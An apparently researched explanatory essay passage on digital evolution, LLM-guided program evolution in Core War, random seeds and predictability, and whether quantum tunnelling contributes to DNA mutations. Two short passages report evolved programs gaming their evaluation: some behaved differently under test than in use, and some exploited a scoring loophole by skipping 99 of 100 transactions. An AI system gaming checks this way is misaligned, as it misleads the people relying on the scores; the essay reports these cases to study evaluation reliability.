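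The details of these results may not carry over to bacteria. Bundy and colleagues limited each population to 3,600 programs, far fewer than the bacteria in a flask, and set a much higher mutation rate per instruction than bacteria have per DNA letter. They present Avida as a way to test general ideas about evolution, not as a simulation of living things.

### Copying that nobody programmed

Tierra and Avida both start with a program that can already copy itself. *Computational Life* (2024) describes an experiment that started with random bytes instead. The researchers filled a grid with 16-byte programs for the Z80, a processor found in many early home computers. They repeatedly joined two neighbouring programs, ran the result and split it back into two. Programs that copied themselves over their neighbours appeared and spread, although nothing rewarded them for any task.

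Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added tasks. They divided 524,288 random programs, each 32 bytes long, into 32 groups. Each group had a different polynomial to calculate, which is an expression such as x² + 3x + 1. This is hard on a Z80, which has no instruction for multiplication. Each round had four steps:

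1. Every program had a 1-in-64 chance of having one byte replaced at random. This mutation was blind, unlike in newer systems where a language model writes the changes.
2. The system ran each program alone and checked its answers for three inputs between 0 and 15.
3. A program that got all three right went on to meet a partner with a probability of 70 to 100 per cent, depending on how few steps it had used. For any other program, the probability was 30 per cent.
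4. The partner was a neighbour 95 per cent of the time, and otherwise any program in the whole population. The system joined the two, ran the combined code and split it again.

Right answers only brought more meetings. To spread, a program still had to contain code that copied it over its partner.

Over a million rounds, self-copying and correct calculation consistently evolved together. The first successful programs copied themselves two bytes at a time, using a long string of instructions that filled all 32 bytes. This left no room for calculation, so the number of solved tasks fell as these programs spread. Programs using LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, later replaced them. LDIR programs needed only a few bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks rose again. Because mutations were less likely to break them, LDIR programs also took over when there were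 no tasks, though more slowly.

When Cicala and colleagues removed LDIR and two related instructions, the programs consistently evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time. The loop took much longer to evolve, and without tasks the change was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

An expert on the Z80 could have predicted that compact, robust copying would win, and LDIR would have been an obvious candidate. The effects of increasing the penalty for using many steps would have been harder to predict. Most programs evolved to stop as soon as they had an answer. In a minority of runs, programs also evolved to behave differently in the test than in meetings, because one storage location usually held a non-zero number in the test and always held zero in a meeting.

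The ancestry of solutions varied more than the solutions themselves. Programs that solved harder polynomials tended to descend from programs that had spread through groups with easier ones, but the easier group differed between runs. In a version where the system copied programs automatically, the ancestors usually came from the same group across runs. At every mutation rate Cicala and colleagues tested, ancestry varied more when copying had to evolve. However, their method records the last solved group that a lineage passed through, which may not be where the useful code arose.

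### Seeds and surprises

None of these results requires real chance. Ordinary software uses pseudo-random numbers, which look random but come from a formula and a starting value, the seed. A toy formula might be: multiply the last number by 5, add 3, divide by 16 and keep the remainder. Two seeds then give:

- Seed 1: 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0 ...
- Seed 2: 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 ...

Suppose a digital organism draws one number for each instruction it copies, and makes an error whenever the number is below 5. The first error comes at the ninth instruction with seed 1 and at the second with seed 2. Running seed 1 again gives the same error in the same place. Real generators use much larger numbers, and their sequences take far longer to repeat.

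Pennock describes an "Exact Repeatability" setting that makes Avida-ED replay a run with the same mutations. Exact repetition is harder when several processors share the work, because the result might otherwise depend on which finishes first. The documentation for NEAT-Python, a library for evolving neural networks, describes one solution, which is to give each network its own random seed.

In *Replaying the Tape*, Taylor and Hallam tested how much the seed matters by running Cosmos, a system similar to Tierra, 19 times with the same ancestors and settings but different seeds. On measures such as the variety of programs, they estimated that each run differed significantly from a third to a half of the others. But the amount of change between sampling points did not differ significantly between runs. They concluded that all the runs behaved in much the same way and that small differences accumulated.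 But with only ten sampling points per run, their test could have missed modest differences in the rate of change.

They also worked out how many runs an experimenter needs to see different outcomes. If a rerun has at most a two-thirds chance of resembling the original, the chance that eight reruns all resemble it is at most (2/3)^8, or about 4 per cent. Nine runs, including the original, should therefore usually produce at least one different outcome. This is a rough rule for systems like Cosmos, where programs interact very little.

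A process can therefore follow fixed rules from a known starting point and still produce results that no one expected before running it. Evolution can be unpredictable in practice without quantum chance, so its unpredictability is not evidence that quantum chance plays a role.

A forecaster who has the software, the starting population and the seed can predict a run exactly by running a copy on a faster computer. If the seed is secret, the forecaster may still be able to find it before long. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, and the forecaster could try each one until the first few mutations matched those in the real run. Running the software with the matching seed would then reproduce all the later mutations too. On the usual account of quantum theory, a forecaster could not work out the time of the next radioactive decay from any record of past ones.

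### Replacing the seed with a quantum source

If a digital organism's random numbers came from radioactive decay, nobody could repeat the run from a seed. Standard physics gives no reason to expect the odds of different outcomes to change, as long as the decay produces numbers with the same statistics as a seeded generator. In *Randomness, Quantum Uncertainty, and Emergence*, the physicist Andreas Schilling proposes testing whether the odds change.

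Schilling hypothesizes that an unknown principle creates order in complex systems by acting within the freedom that quantum uncertainty leaves. The proposed test uses two artificial neural networks that are identical except for their source of random numbers. At points where small changes can have large effects, one network uses pseudo-random numbers and the other uses numbers from a quantum source. Both learn from the same data, and the experimenters compare the networks' speed or accuracy. Schilling also allows for other complex systems, and Avida would be a natural choice because a number generator already supplies all its chance events.

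One run of each kind would show very little, since two runs with different seeds also differ. Experimenters would need many runs of each kind and several pseudo-random formulas, in case a flaw in one formula caused the difference.

If the quantum version did reliably better and no other explanation worked, Schilling would take this as a sign of an unknown law of nature. But the software receives only a list of numbers. If someone recorded the quantum numbers and fed them into an identical copy, the copy would behave exactly the same way. Any advantage would therefore have to come from a pattern in the numbers, which physicists could look for directly. Schilling expects such patterns, but only over long periods.

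If the two versions did equally well, that would count against Schilling's hypothesis, at least for the systems tested. It would suggest that a quantum source changes which run occurs but not the odds. It would not show whether quantum events are truly random, because Bohm's deterministic theory predicts the same statistics.

Schilling reports no results from such a test. The closest evidence comes from networks built with memristors, electronic components whose instability supplies physical noise. Some of these networks have reportedly been faster or more accurate than software networks, but Schilling considers it unclear whether their noise is equivalent to noise from a true quantum source. Memristor networks also differ from software networks in many other ways, any of which could explain the advantage.

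## Programs mutated by language models: why independent runs converge

In Tierra and Avida, programs mutate through random errors. In many newer systems, a large language model (LLM) makes the changes instead. An LLM is an AI trained on enormous amounts of text, including computer code, to predict what comes next. The evolutionary system gives the LLM a program, prompts it for a modified version, runs that version and then keeps or discards it.

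Programs mutated by a language model still evolve through variation, inheritance and selection, but the model can rewrite several lines together so that they still fit, and its instructions usually include the program's purpose. Nobody can list the odds of its next edit the way Ray could state the odds of a flipped bit, because they depend on the program, the wording of the request and the model's training. But if some edits are much more likely than others, evolution may become easier to forecast, because runs that start differently could keep arriving at the same few programs.

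### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) evolved programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which players write short programs called warriors. The warriors fight inside a simulated computer with 8,000 memory cells. The simulator places them at random and runs one instruction from each in turn. A warrior can start extra processes, and it survives until all its processes have stopped. A process stops when it reaches an instruction called DAT, so warriors attack by writing DATs where their opponents are about to run. Some warriors scatter DATs across memory, some copy themselves, and some search for the enemy before attacking.

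Each run began with one warrior written by a person. In the first round, the system evolved a new warrior to beat it. In each later round, the system evolved another to beat the original and all previous winners, which stayed unchanged. Kumar and colleagues also tried limiting the opponents to the most recent winners. The name refers to Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who must keep running to stay in the same place, as species may have to keep adapting because their competitors do.

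A warrior's fitness depends on how long it survives and how quickly its opponents die. In a battle between two warriors, 2 points are spread evenly over up to 80,000 steps, and the survivors split each step's portion. If both last to the end, each scores 1. If one kills the other a quarter of the way through, the winner scores 1.75 and the loser 0.25.

Within a round, the search could easily get stuck polishing one mediocre design. To prevent this, the system keeps an archive in the form of a grid. One axis is the number of processes a warrior starts, and the other is how much of the memory it uses. Each cell holds the best warrior of that kind so far, and the search repeats four steps:

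1. Pick a warrior from the archive at random.
2. Ask the language model to modify it in a way that could improve its performance.
3. Run the new warrior against the current opponents.
4. Put it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or its occupant has a lower fitness.

An unusual warrior therefore competes only with others of its kind, and may later lead to a better one. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, the search produced worse warriors, especially in later rounds.

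The main experiment had 96 independent runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior. The researchers averaged results over 1,920 archives, or 20 rounds per run. To measure how well a warrior coped with new opponents, they pitted it one-on-one against 317 human-written warriors. The share it beat or tied, which they called its generality, rose on average over the rounds. One evolved warrior beat or tied 84.5 per cent, while warriors evolved against only one opponent averaged 27.9 per cent.

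The warriors also came to behave more alike. Kumar and colleagues treated each warrior's scores against the human opponents as a profile, and these profiles varied less across the 96 runs as the rounds went on. The effect was weak and showed up only in the average over many runs. Based on the curve they fitted, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

The code from different runs did not become more alike. The researchers compared programs using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. The spread of these numbers across runs stayed about the same. Similarly, Lenski's bacteria all grew faster on glucose but rarely shared the exact same mutation.

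A forecaster could therefore predict roughly how well a late warrior will do against opponents it has never met, but not what instructions it will contain. Given the warrior's code, the forecaster could estimate its generality without running any battles. A simple formula based on the embeddings explained 46 per cent of the variation in generality among warriors that the researchers had not used to fit it. Measuring generality directly takes 317 battles, each averaged over 20 simulations.

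However, "behaviour" here means a warrior's results, not its methods. Two warriors that beat the same opponents have similar profiles even if one scatters DAT instructions and the other copies itself. Some of the convergence might therefore come simply from all the warriors getting better.

Sakana AI, which did the research with MIT, compares the result on its *Digital Red Queen* web page to the separate evolution of wings in birds and bats. But all 96 runs used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, with the same instructions, so they had a lot in common before they converged, as did the feathered dinosaurs that evolved flight more than once.

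### Mutation without selection

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) gave a language model a short program and asked for a mutated version, then gave it that version and asked again, for 300 steps. They removed selection by keeping every valid program, good or bad.

The programs steer an imaginary agent around a grid. A program might tell the agent to turn left if there is a wall ahead and otherwise to move forward. Gurkan and colleagues counted how many different programs and "skeletons", which are programs with the details removed, each chain visited. Changing "turn left" to "turn right" makes a new program with the same skeleton, while adding a second condition makes a new skeleton.

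In the largest experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, produced 150 chains from 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs. Of the chains, 71 per cent visited fewer than 100 programs and 87 per cent visited fewer than 20 skeletons. If a chain visits fewer than 20 skeletons in 300 steps, more than 93 per cent of its steps must lead to a skeleton it has already visited. Some chains eventually alternated between two programs.

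For comparison, the researchers also ran chains in which a computer replaced a random part of the program with random code. The table shows averages over 30 chains for each wording.

| Source of the mutations | Different programs | Different skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | about 270 | about 143 |
| Model asked for "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Model asked for "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
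| Model asked for a "slightly restructured" program | 44 | 16 |
| Model asked for "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

Some of the repetition reflects the requests, many of which asked for small changes. Random replacement can change most of a program at once, so comparing it with the language model's mutations isn't entirely fair. Still, 300 small changes can take a program far from where it started unless they keep undoing each other, as they usually did here.

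The effect of a request's wording was hard to guess. From the smallest starting program, five requests for slight, minor or small changes produced only four programs each, while the request for "minor but meaningful" changes produced 41. But repeated chains with the same wording gave similar counts, so a short trial is a better guide to the count than reading the request.

The model mattered too. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all sharing one skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini, when allowed to reason before answering, produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons. Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain for each combination of model and wording, and all seven models they tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026. They also used only one programming language, a very restricted one that models have seen much less often than ordinary code.

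Even if each chain keeps returning to a few forms, different chains may return to different ones. Buri's fly populations, for example, lost variety while becoming more different from one another. Gurkan and colleagues counted repeats within each chain, not overlaps between chains. A language model's biases will make separate runs converge only if they favour the same forms whatever program a run starts from.

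### Selection or the model?

Digital Red Queen's runs might have converged because selection kept leading to the same good solution, or because of mutation bias, meaning that the language model kept generating the same kinds of program.

Selection clearly accounts for much of the convergence. Warriors that GPT-4.1 mini wrote in one go beat only 1.7 per cent of human-written warriors on average, so the successful behaviour was not simply the model's default output. The code also stayed varied across runs, which would be unexpected if the model's mutations steadily pushed every program towards the same form.

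This evidence doesn't rule out mutation bias. The model wrote every warrior after the first, so any bias could have affected the code before the first round ended. An embedding may also reflect names and comments, not only what the code does. Gurkan and colleagues suggest that in some cases selection may hide convergence in a program's structure without preventing it.

Code can converge under selection. *MadEvolve* (2026) describes a system that evolves programs for cosmology in several partly separate populations, or "islands". In several early runs, all the islands ended up with nearly identical programs. The developers found that favouring the best programs too strongly trapped the search in minor variations, and that using an archive together with separate islands kept it varied. This suggests that the convergence was at least partly due to selection.

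The choice of model also matters when the selection rule is fixed. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same eight tasks, with the same starting population and selection rule for each task. Models that were about equally good at solving a task in a single attempt could have very different results after 30 generations. The most successful models made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of possible solutions. Producing more unusual solutions did not by itself lead to better results.

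If the model largely determines the result, evolution should do little better than asking the model for many separate solutions and keeping the best. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that, in every setting tested, at least one simple method of this kind did as well as a purpose-built evolutionary system on the same budget. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) disputes how widely this holds, because the simple methods did not consistently beat the two leading evolutionary systems and did worse on its own three tasks. In Core War, warriors evolved separately against each human opponent together beat 89.1 per cent of them, compared with 22.1 per cent for a best-of-eight method without evolution. But the comparison favours evolution, which had 1,000 attempts per opponent.

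### An experiment to separate them

The clearest test would be to repeat Digital Red Queen many times, changing the language model in some runs and the selection in others. The two explanations predict different results:

| Change | If selection causes convergence | If mutation bias causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, same opponents | All runs converge on similar behaviour | Runs converge only with others that use the same model |
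| Same model, different goals | Runs converge only with others that have the same goal | All runs still converge |
| Same model, survivors picked at random | Runs stop converging | Runs still converge |
| Random mutation, same opponents | Runs converge, perhaps slowly | Runs do not converge |

Researchers could compare how much runs differ on average when they use the same model and when they use different models. If the averages are equal, the choice of model does not affect where runs end up. If runs with different models differ much more, mutation bias is important. A mixed result is quite possible, since selection can only choose among the programs that the model proposes.

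Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, came closest to this experiment. They ran four Digital Red Queen searches that shared their winners, using either four different models or four copies of one, with the same total number of requests to the models in both cases. The searches filled 80.6 per cent of the archive's cells with four different models, compared with 59.0 per cent for copies of one model and 63.0 per cent for a single search. Different models therefore tend to produce different kinds of warrior even under the same form of selection. But they measured variety within linked searches, not whether separate runs converged.

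Swapping models is also an imperfect control, because models trained on similar text may share preferences. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. It found that much of the similarity came from answering the same question, but that this did not explain all of it. If different models converged in Core War, a shared bias could still be the cause.

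Random mutation avoids that problem, but most random changes to a warrior produce a program that doesn't work, so these runs might need far more attempts. A simpler task may be more practical. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026), a study of error-correcting codes, a conventional evolutionary algorithm used 14,000 evaluations and scored 47 per cent higher on one measure than the language model, which used 213,000. The comparison was uneven because the two methods had different feedback, but it shows that random mutation can be workable.

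Digital Red Queen instructs the model to improve warriors, so they might get better even in runs without selection, where the system would pick survivors at random. A neutral request, like the one Gurkan and colleagues used in many of their chains, would reduce this problem.

### What a forecaster would need to know

If selection causes most of the convergence, a forecaster should study the task and how the system scores it. The forecast should still hold with a different language model, as long as that model can find the good solutions. It would mostly predict the direction of change, and would describe behaviour more than code. Forecasting becomes harder when the scoring changes too, as in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), where the programs that judge candidates evolve alongside them.

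If mutation bias is the main cause, the forecaster needs access to the model and the exact prompt. Generating a few hundred mutations without selection would show which forms recur. That could allow fairly good statistical predictions about the code itself, but they might fail if someone changed the model or the prompt. Developers can also alter the bias deliberately. In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) trained a model to make low-, medium- or high-strength mutations on request, and the strength setting systematically changed the kinds of edit it made.

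A few similar runs can give false confidence. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each with the same language model. One task was to schedule 100 database transactions as efficiently as possible, but the scoring program never checked whether the schedule was complete. In 2 of the 40 runs with one method, the evolved program scheduled one transaction, skipped the other 99 and scored about four times as much as any earlier result.

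If each run has a 1 in 20 chance of finding a loophole in the scoring program, three runs would all miss it 86 per cent of the time, and it would take 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Researchers in this field usually report between one and three runs. Someone who read the scoring program carefully could spot the loophole without running anything, but could not predict which runs would find it.

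## Mutations in DNA: whether quantum chance reaches evolution

In a digital organism, a random number generator determines which instruction changes. In a living cell, mutations arise from the behavior of molecules, which obey quantum theory. If a quantum event determines whether a mutation happens, and that mutation changes a whole population, even a forecaster with a complete description of every cell might be unable to predict the outcome.

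### How a moving proton could cause a mutation

DNA has two strands that carry four chemical bases: adenine (A), thymine (T), guanine (G) and cytosine (C). A on one strand pairs with T on the other, and G pairs with C. Hydrogen bonds hold each pair together. In each bond, a hydrogen nucleus, which is a single proton, is attached to one base and also attracted to the other.

Before a cell divides, an enzyme called a helicase separates the strands. Another enzyme, DNA polymerase, then builds a new partner for each strand by matching the letters. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick suggested that the matching could go wrong if one of a base's hydrogen atoms was in an unusual place. Chemists call such a rearranged form a tautomer and mark it with an asterisk. The rare form A* can pair with C, and a mutation then follows in three steps:

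1. The polymerase meets A* and puts a C opposite it.
2. The hydrogen atom moves back, so A* becomes an ordinary A again.
3. At the next copying, the A receives a T as usual, but the C receives a G. One of the new DNA molecules now has a G–C pair where there used to be an A–T pair.

In 1963 the chemist Per-Olov Löwdin proposed that protons reach the unusual position by quantum tunnelling. A proton in a hydrogen bond has two possible positions, one near each base, with an energy barrier between them. In pre-quantum physics, it can cross only if heat gives it enough energy to get over the barrier. In quantum theory, the proton behaves partly like a wave that extends through the barrier, so it is sometimes found on the far side without that energy. According to *Quantum Indeterminism and Evolutionary Biology*, by the philosopher Stamos (2001), Löwdin expected a second proton to cross the other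 way, which would keep both bases electrically neutral and turn both into tautomers.

The idea was plausible but very hard to test, and there were rival explanations. For example, G and T can pair slightly out of position without either being a tautomer. According to Stamos, one geneticist wrote in 1994 that no data linked tautomers to even a single spontaneous mutation. *Quantum measurement and thermally assisted proton tunnelling* (2013) noted that, fifty years after Löwdin's proposal, no experiment had shown that tunnelling is necessary to explain mutations.

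### How common is the rare form?

Pre-quantum physics gives a simple estimate of how many G–C pairs should be in the rare form, G*–C*, at any moment:

rare pairs / ordinary pairs = e^(−energy gap / thermal energy)

The energy gap is the extra energy of the rare form, about 0.435 electronvolts. Thermal energy is the typical energy of random motion, about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. The ratio of rare to common forms is therefore e^(−0.435/0.026), or e^(−16.7), which is about one pair in 18 million.

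Slocombe, Sacchi and Al-Khalili (2022), in *An open quantum systems approach to proton tunnelling in DNA*, instead simulated the proton as a quantum particle interacting with its surroundings. They calculated that one G–C pair in about 5,800 is in the rare form, about 3,200 times the simple estimate, and that tunnelling makes the pair switch between its two forms about 100,000 times faster.

The speed matters because critics had argued that G*–C* reverts too quickly to survive while the helicase separates the strands. Slocombe and colleagues replied that the lifetime of any one tautomer is unimportant if new ones keep forming, because only the share of pairs in the rare form at separation matters.

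However, faster switching doesn't by itself change that share, because pairs also switch back faster. In the published figures, an ordinary pair switches to the rare form about 761,000 times a second, and the rare form switches back 17 trillion times a second. Dividing the first rate by the second gives one in 22 million, which is close to the simple estimate and far below one in 5,800.

A referee had raised this problem with the draft, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. The referee thought the higher share was an improvement on earlier calculations, but attributed it to how the proton occupies its energy levels, a quantum effect other than tunnelling. Another referee worried that the results might come from a correction the researchers had made to their equations, and wanted them to test the correction first on a system with known rates. The researchers later showed that switching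 would remain fast even with a barrier 50 per cent higher. But nobody had measured the switching rate in G–C pairs, so they couldn't check their figure directly.

Observed mutation rates can't settle the matter either. Slocombe and colleagues cite a rate of about one mutation per 100 million base pairs, roughly 17,000 times lower than the share of pairs they calculated to be in the rare form. They attribute the difference to efficient DNA repair. It could also arise because the rare form is less common than they calculated or seldom leads to a copying error.

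Simulations disagree about what happens when the helicase arrives. Slocombe, Winokan and colleagues (2022), in *Proton transfer during DNA strand separation*, calculated that pulling the strands apart raises the barrier and traps tautomers in their rare form. But *Multiscale simulations reveal the role of PcrA helicase*, which included a realistic helicase, found that the enzyme makes G*–C* less stable than it is in isolated DNA. The helicase may therefore protect against these mutations.

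A–T pairs probably produce fewer tautomers than G–C pairs. Using a simplified model that holds the bases rigid, Wleklińska and Spisak (2026) calculated in *The Rigid Double Harmonic Oscillator Model of DNA Base Pairs* that protons cross in A–T pairs at about a tenth of the rate in G–C pairs. The rare A–T form might still matter during copying. According to *Tautomerisation Mechanisms in the Adenine-Thymine Nucleobase Pair during DNA Strand Separation*, it becomes stable once the strands are more than 0.044 nanometres further apart than usual, but the energy barrier to forming it also rises as the strands separate, which makes it less likely to form.

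### What experiments have found

The experimental evidence is better for G–T mispairs, which form when the wrong base enters the polymerase during copying. G and T normally sit slightly out of position, and the polymerase usually doesn't add the wrong base to the new strand. If a proton moves, the pair can take the shape of a normal pair, and the polymerase may then add the wrong base.

Researchers have detected this change in short pieces of DNA using nuclear magnetic resonance, which reveals changes in the surroundings of atomic nuclei. X-ray images of a polymerase have shown a C–A mispair in the shape of a normal pair, a shape it can take only if a proton has moved. Neither result shows how the proton moved.

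One group tested for tunnelling by repeating the G–T experiment in heavy water, which contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen about twice as heavy as usual. Heavier particles tunnel less easily, and the change was about three times slower. This supports tunnelling, but extra mass can also slow particles that cross the barrier without tunnelling. Slocombe, Sacchi and Al-Khalili call for measurements at different temperatures, because cooling almost stops protons from climbing the barrier but has much less effect on tunnelling.

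Calculations suggest that tunnelling plays a limited part in the first step. Slocombe, Winokan and colleagues (2022), in *Quantum Tunnelling Effects in the Guanine-Thymine Wobble Misincorporation via Tautomerism*, found that tunnelling increased the rate by only 2 per cent when they considered the whole change of shape. It increased the rate 99-fold when they started from a squeezed arrangement of the bases, but in their simulation of the polymerase, the bases were in that arrangement only about 0.003 per cent of the time.

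Tao, Giese and York (2024), in *Electronic and Nuclear Quantum Effects on Proton Transfer Reactions*, explain why the effect might be small. The slow step is the bases sliding past each other, not the proton crossing the barrier. In their simulation, quantum effects made the pair switch between its two tautomeric forms more than a hundred times faster but barely changed how common the tautomers were. The simulation did not include the polymerase, which could change the result.

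Nobody has measured how many mutations in living cells depend on tunnelling. Growing cells in heavy water would not be enough to find out, because heavy water also interferes with their proteins. Gassab, Adams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* that later checks and repairs may hide any effect tunnelling has on how often a wrong letter enters the polymerase's active site. They suggest studying the polymerase directly with different forms of hydrogen and at different temperatures, while measuring wrong insertions separately from proofreading.

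In their review *Quantum biology*, Sung and Cheong (2026) write more confidently that tunnelling "introduces an intrinsic quantum contribution to mutation rates", but elsewhere they call this contribution only "possible". The evidence supports the more cautious wording.

Quantum chance could also affect DNA without tunnelling. Radioactive decay is a quantum event, and the radiation it releases can damage DNA and cause a mutation. Stamos suggests another route, in which quantum effects may alter how water molecules jostle the polymerase. No one had modelled the size of that effect, but collisions can amplify very small uncertainties. Quantum chance therefore probably causes some mutations, though their share of the total is unknown.

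### The philosophers' dispute

Evolutionary theory is full of probabilities. In the 1990s, philosophers of biology argued about whether this is because evolution involves real chance or because biologists lack information.

Brandon and Carson (1996), in *The Indeterministic Character of Evolutionary Theory*, took the first view. One of their arguments was that quantum uncertainty in DNA can "percolate" up to affect whole populations. They imagined a population with two variants of a gene, A and a, in which the more common variant is always fitter. If a share p of the population has A, then A's fitness is p and a's is 1 − p. When p is exactly one half, neither variant has an advantage.

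Suppose a population of 1,000 has 500 of each, and a mutation turns one a into an A. Multiplying each variant's numbers by its fitness gives their ratio in the next generation:

501 × 0.501 : 499 × 0.499, or about 50.2 : 49.8

If nothing else disturbs the population, A's lead roughly doubles every generation at first, and after ten generations A makes up 98 per cent. If the mutation had turned an A into an a, the other variant would have taken over instead.

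In a real population of 1,000, something other than the mutation would almost certainly disturb the balance. Genetic drift typically moves the share of A by about 1.6 percentage points in a generation, while the mutation moves it by only 0.1. The mutation could still make the difference if everything else were very finely balanced, but it would seldom decide the outcome alone.

Graves, Horan and Rosenberg (1999) made a similar objection in *Is Indeterminism the Source of the Statistical Character of Evolutionary Theory?* They pointed out that the example treats everything except one mutation as certain. They also thought a single quantum event was extremely unlikely to turn one variant of a gene into another. Turning one base into another would involve many small events, whose uncertainties should largely average out. Even a successful change might have little effect, because different DNA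 sequences can produce the same protein and many changes to a protein hardly matter.

Their main objection was that such events, even if they happen, do not explain why evolutionary theory is statistical. Physicists can describe large objects without probabilities even though those objects consist of quantum particles. On this view, which follows Laplace, biologists use probabilities because they don't know all the causes of survival and reproduction.

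Stamos answered the claim about rarity with details of how mutation works. A mutation only requires the polymerase to insert the wrong base, not one base to turn into another. About three-quarters of the possible single-letter changes in protein-coding DNA alter the resulting protein. In sickle-cell disease, one changed letter replaces one of the 146 building blocks in a chain of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. Two copies of the altered gene cause severe anaemia, but a single copy gives some protection against malaria. A later mutation could reverse such a change, but reversals are much rarer than mutations that damage a gene.

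Stamos is right that small quantum events need not average out. They average out in a billiard ball because its motion depends on the combined effect of a huge number of particles. But when a letter in DNA changes, the cell copies that change rather than averaging it with the other letters, and selection can spread the copies through a population. Stamos established that quantum events could cause mutations, but not how often they do. The G–C estimate Stamos relied on, between one rare pair in a million and one in a billion, also came from a calculation.

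Graves and colleagues have the better argument about why evolutionary theory is statistical. In *Probability, Indeterminism and Biological Processes*, the philosopher Charlotte Werndl points out that the theory deliberately leaves out details unrelated to organisms' traits, such as where lightning strikes. An all-knowing being would account for the lightning and would not need the theory's probabilities. If some quantum chance remained, that being would use the odds from physics instead. Even if every mutation followed fixed rules, biologists would still need probabilities to describe drift, so quantum chance may affect evolution without being the reason the theory is statistical.

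### When one mutation matters

A single mutation matters most when the population would have to wait a long time for another like it. The wait depends on how often the mutation happens and how often it survives.

Most helpful mutations disappear. Suppose a mutation gives its carriers a 1 per cent advantage, so they leave 1.01 offspring on average while others leave 1. The first carrier may still leave none. If P is the chance that its line survives and spreads, and s is its advantage, a standard model of random reproduction gives:

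1 − P = e^(−(1 + s)P)

The left side is the chance that the line dies out, and the right side is the chance that none of the first carrier's offspring starts a line that lasts. When s is small, the solution is approximately P = 2s, which the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane published in 1927. With s = 0.01, the mutation spreads about 2 per cent of the time and otherwise disappears.

Suppose this mutation occurs once in every billion copies of the gene. A population of a million produces one new mutant every thousand generations on average. Only one in 50 succeeds, so the average wait for a success is 50,000 generations. A population of ten billion produces an average of ten new mutants every generation, so the average wait is five generations.

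| Population | New mutants per generation | Average wait for a success | Range covering 80 per cent of waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.001 | 50,000 generations | about 5,000 to 115,000 |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 500 generations | about 50 to 1,150 |
| 10 billion | 10 | 5 generations | about 1 to 12 |

A successful mutation then needs time to spread. With a 1 per cent advantage, it takes roughly 1,000 generations to reach half of the smallest population and 2,000 to reach half of the largest. In the largest population, if one successful mutation had not happened, another would probably have replaced it within a dozen generations, a small delay compared with 2,000. A forecaster could therefore predict fairly accurately when the trait would become common there, without knowing what caused any of the mutations.

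In the population of a million, a successful mutation usually takes far longer to arise than to spread. Removing the first one would delay the trait by another 50,000 generations on average. During that time the environment might change, or a different mutation might make this one useless. A single quantum event could therefore alter the population's history, but only if the mutant was among the 2 per cent that survive.

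Large populations can also be unpredictable. If the mutation occurred once in a million billion copies, the average wait in the population of ten billion would be five million generations. Citrate use in Lenski's bacteria was hard to predict partly because it depended on a very rare mutation and on earlier mutations that made the rare one useful. Even when a trait is almost certain to evolve quickly, chance determines which individual's descendants take over. That individual's other mutations may spread too, particularly in asexual populations.

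The calculation assumes a steady population with no competing mutations, but it works whether the mutations come from quantum events, heat or a computer's random number generator. Real quantum chance would matter only to a forecaster trying to predict outcomes more accurately than these probabilities allow.

### Could a better theory remove the chance?

Knowing more biology can make predictions of mutations more accurate. In one set of figures that Stamos cites, G and C each account for nearly 30 per cent of mutations, and A and T for about 20 per cent each. Knowing the neighbouring letters and the cell's repair enzymes can improve the prediction further. But predicting exactly which copy will mutate might require facts that quantum theory leaves out, which physicists call hidden variables.

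In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved a theorem that limits what hidden variables could be like. In a simplified version, two paired photons, or particles of light, travel to separate filters, and each filter either lets its photon through or blocks it. Experimenters set each filter to 0, 60 or 120 degrees. Whenever both filters have the same setting, either both photons pass or both are blocked.

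If experimenters measure the two photons in each pair at different angles, chosen randomly from 0, 60 and 120 degrees, quantum theory predicts that the photons will do the same thing only one-quarter of the time. That is too low for an obvious explanation, which is that both photons carry the same hidden list of what to do at each angle, such as "through at 0, through at 60, blocked at 120". With three angles and only two possible results, at least two entries on any list must be the same, so the photons would do the same thing at least one-third of the time.

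Experiments on closely related arrangements, including those by Alain Aspect's group in Paris in the early 1980s, agree with quantum theory, so at least one assumption behind the hidden lists must be wrong. The setting of one filter may affect the distant photon faster than light could travel between them, the experimenters' choices may somehow be linked to the lists in advance, or a measurement may not have just one result.

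Brandon and Carson wrote that Bell's theorem rules out any deterministic theory with hidden variables. Graves and colleagues point out that this claim is too strong. If the other two assumptions hold, the theorem rules out only local theories, in which no influence travels faster than light. A deterministic theory that allows faster-than-light influences can survive.

In a 2011 paper titled *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power*, the physicists Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner argued that hidden information could neither determine the result of a measurement nor improve the odds of predicting it, for example from 50 per cent to 60. Their proof assumes that quantum theory's predictions are correct and that experimenters can choose their measurements freely. They define a free choice as one that is unrelated to anything it could not influence at or below the speed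 of light, including hidden information.

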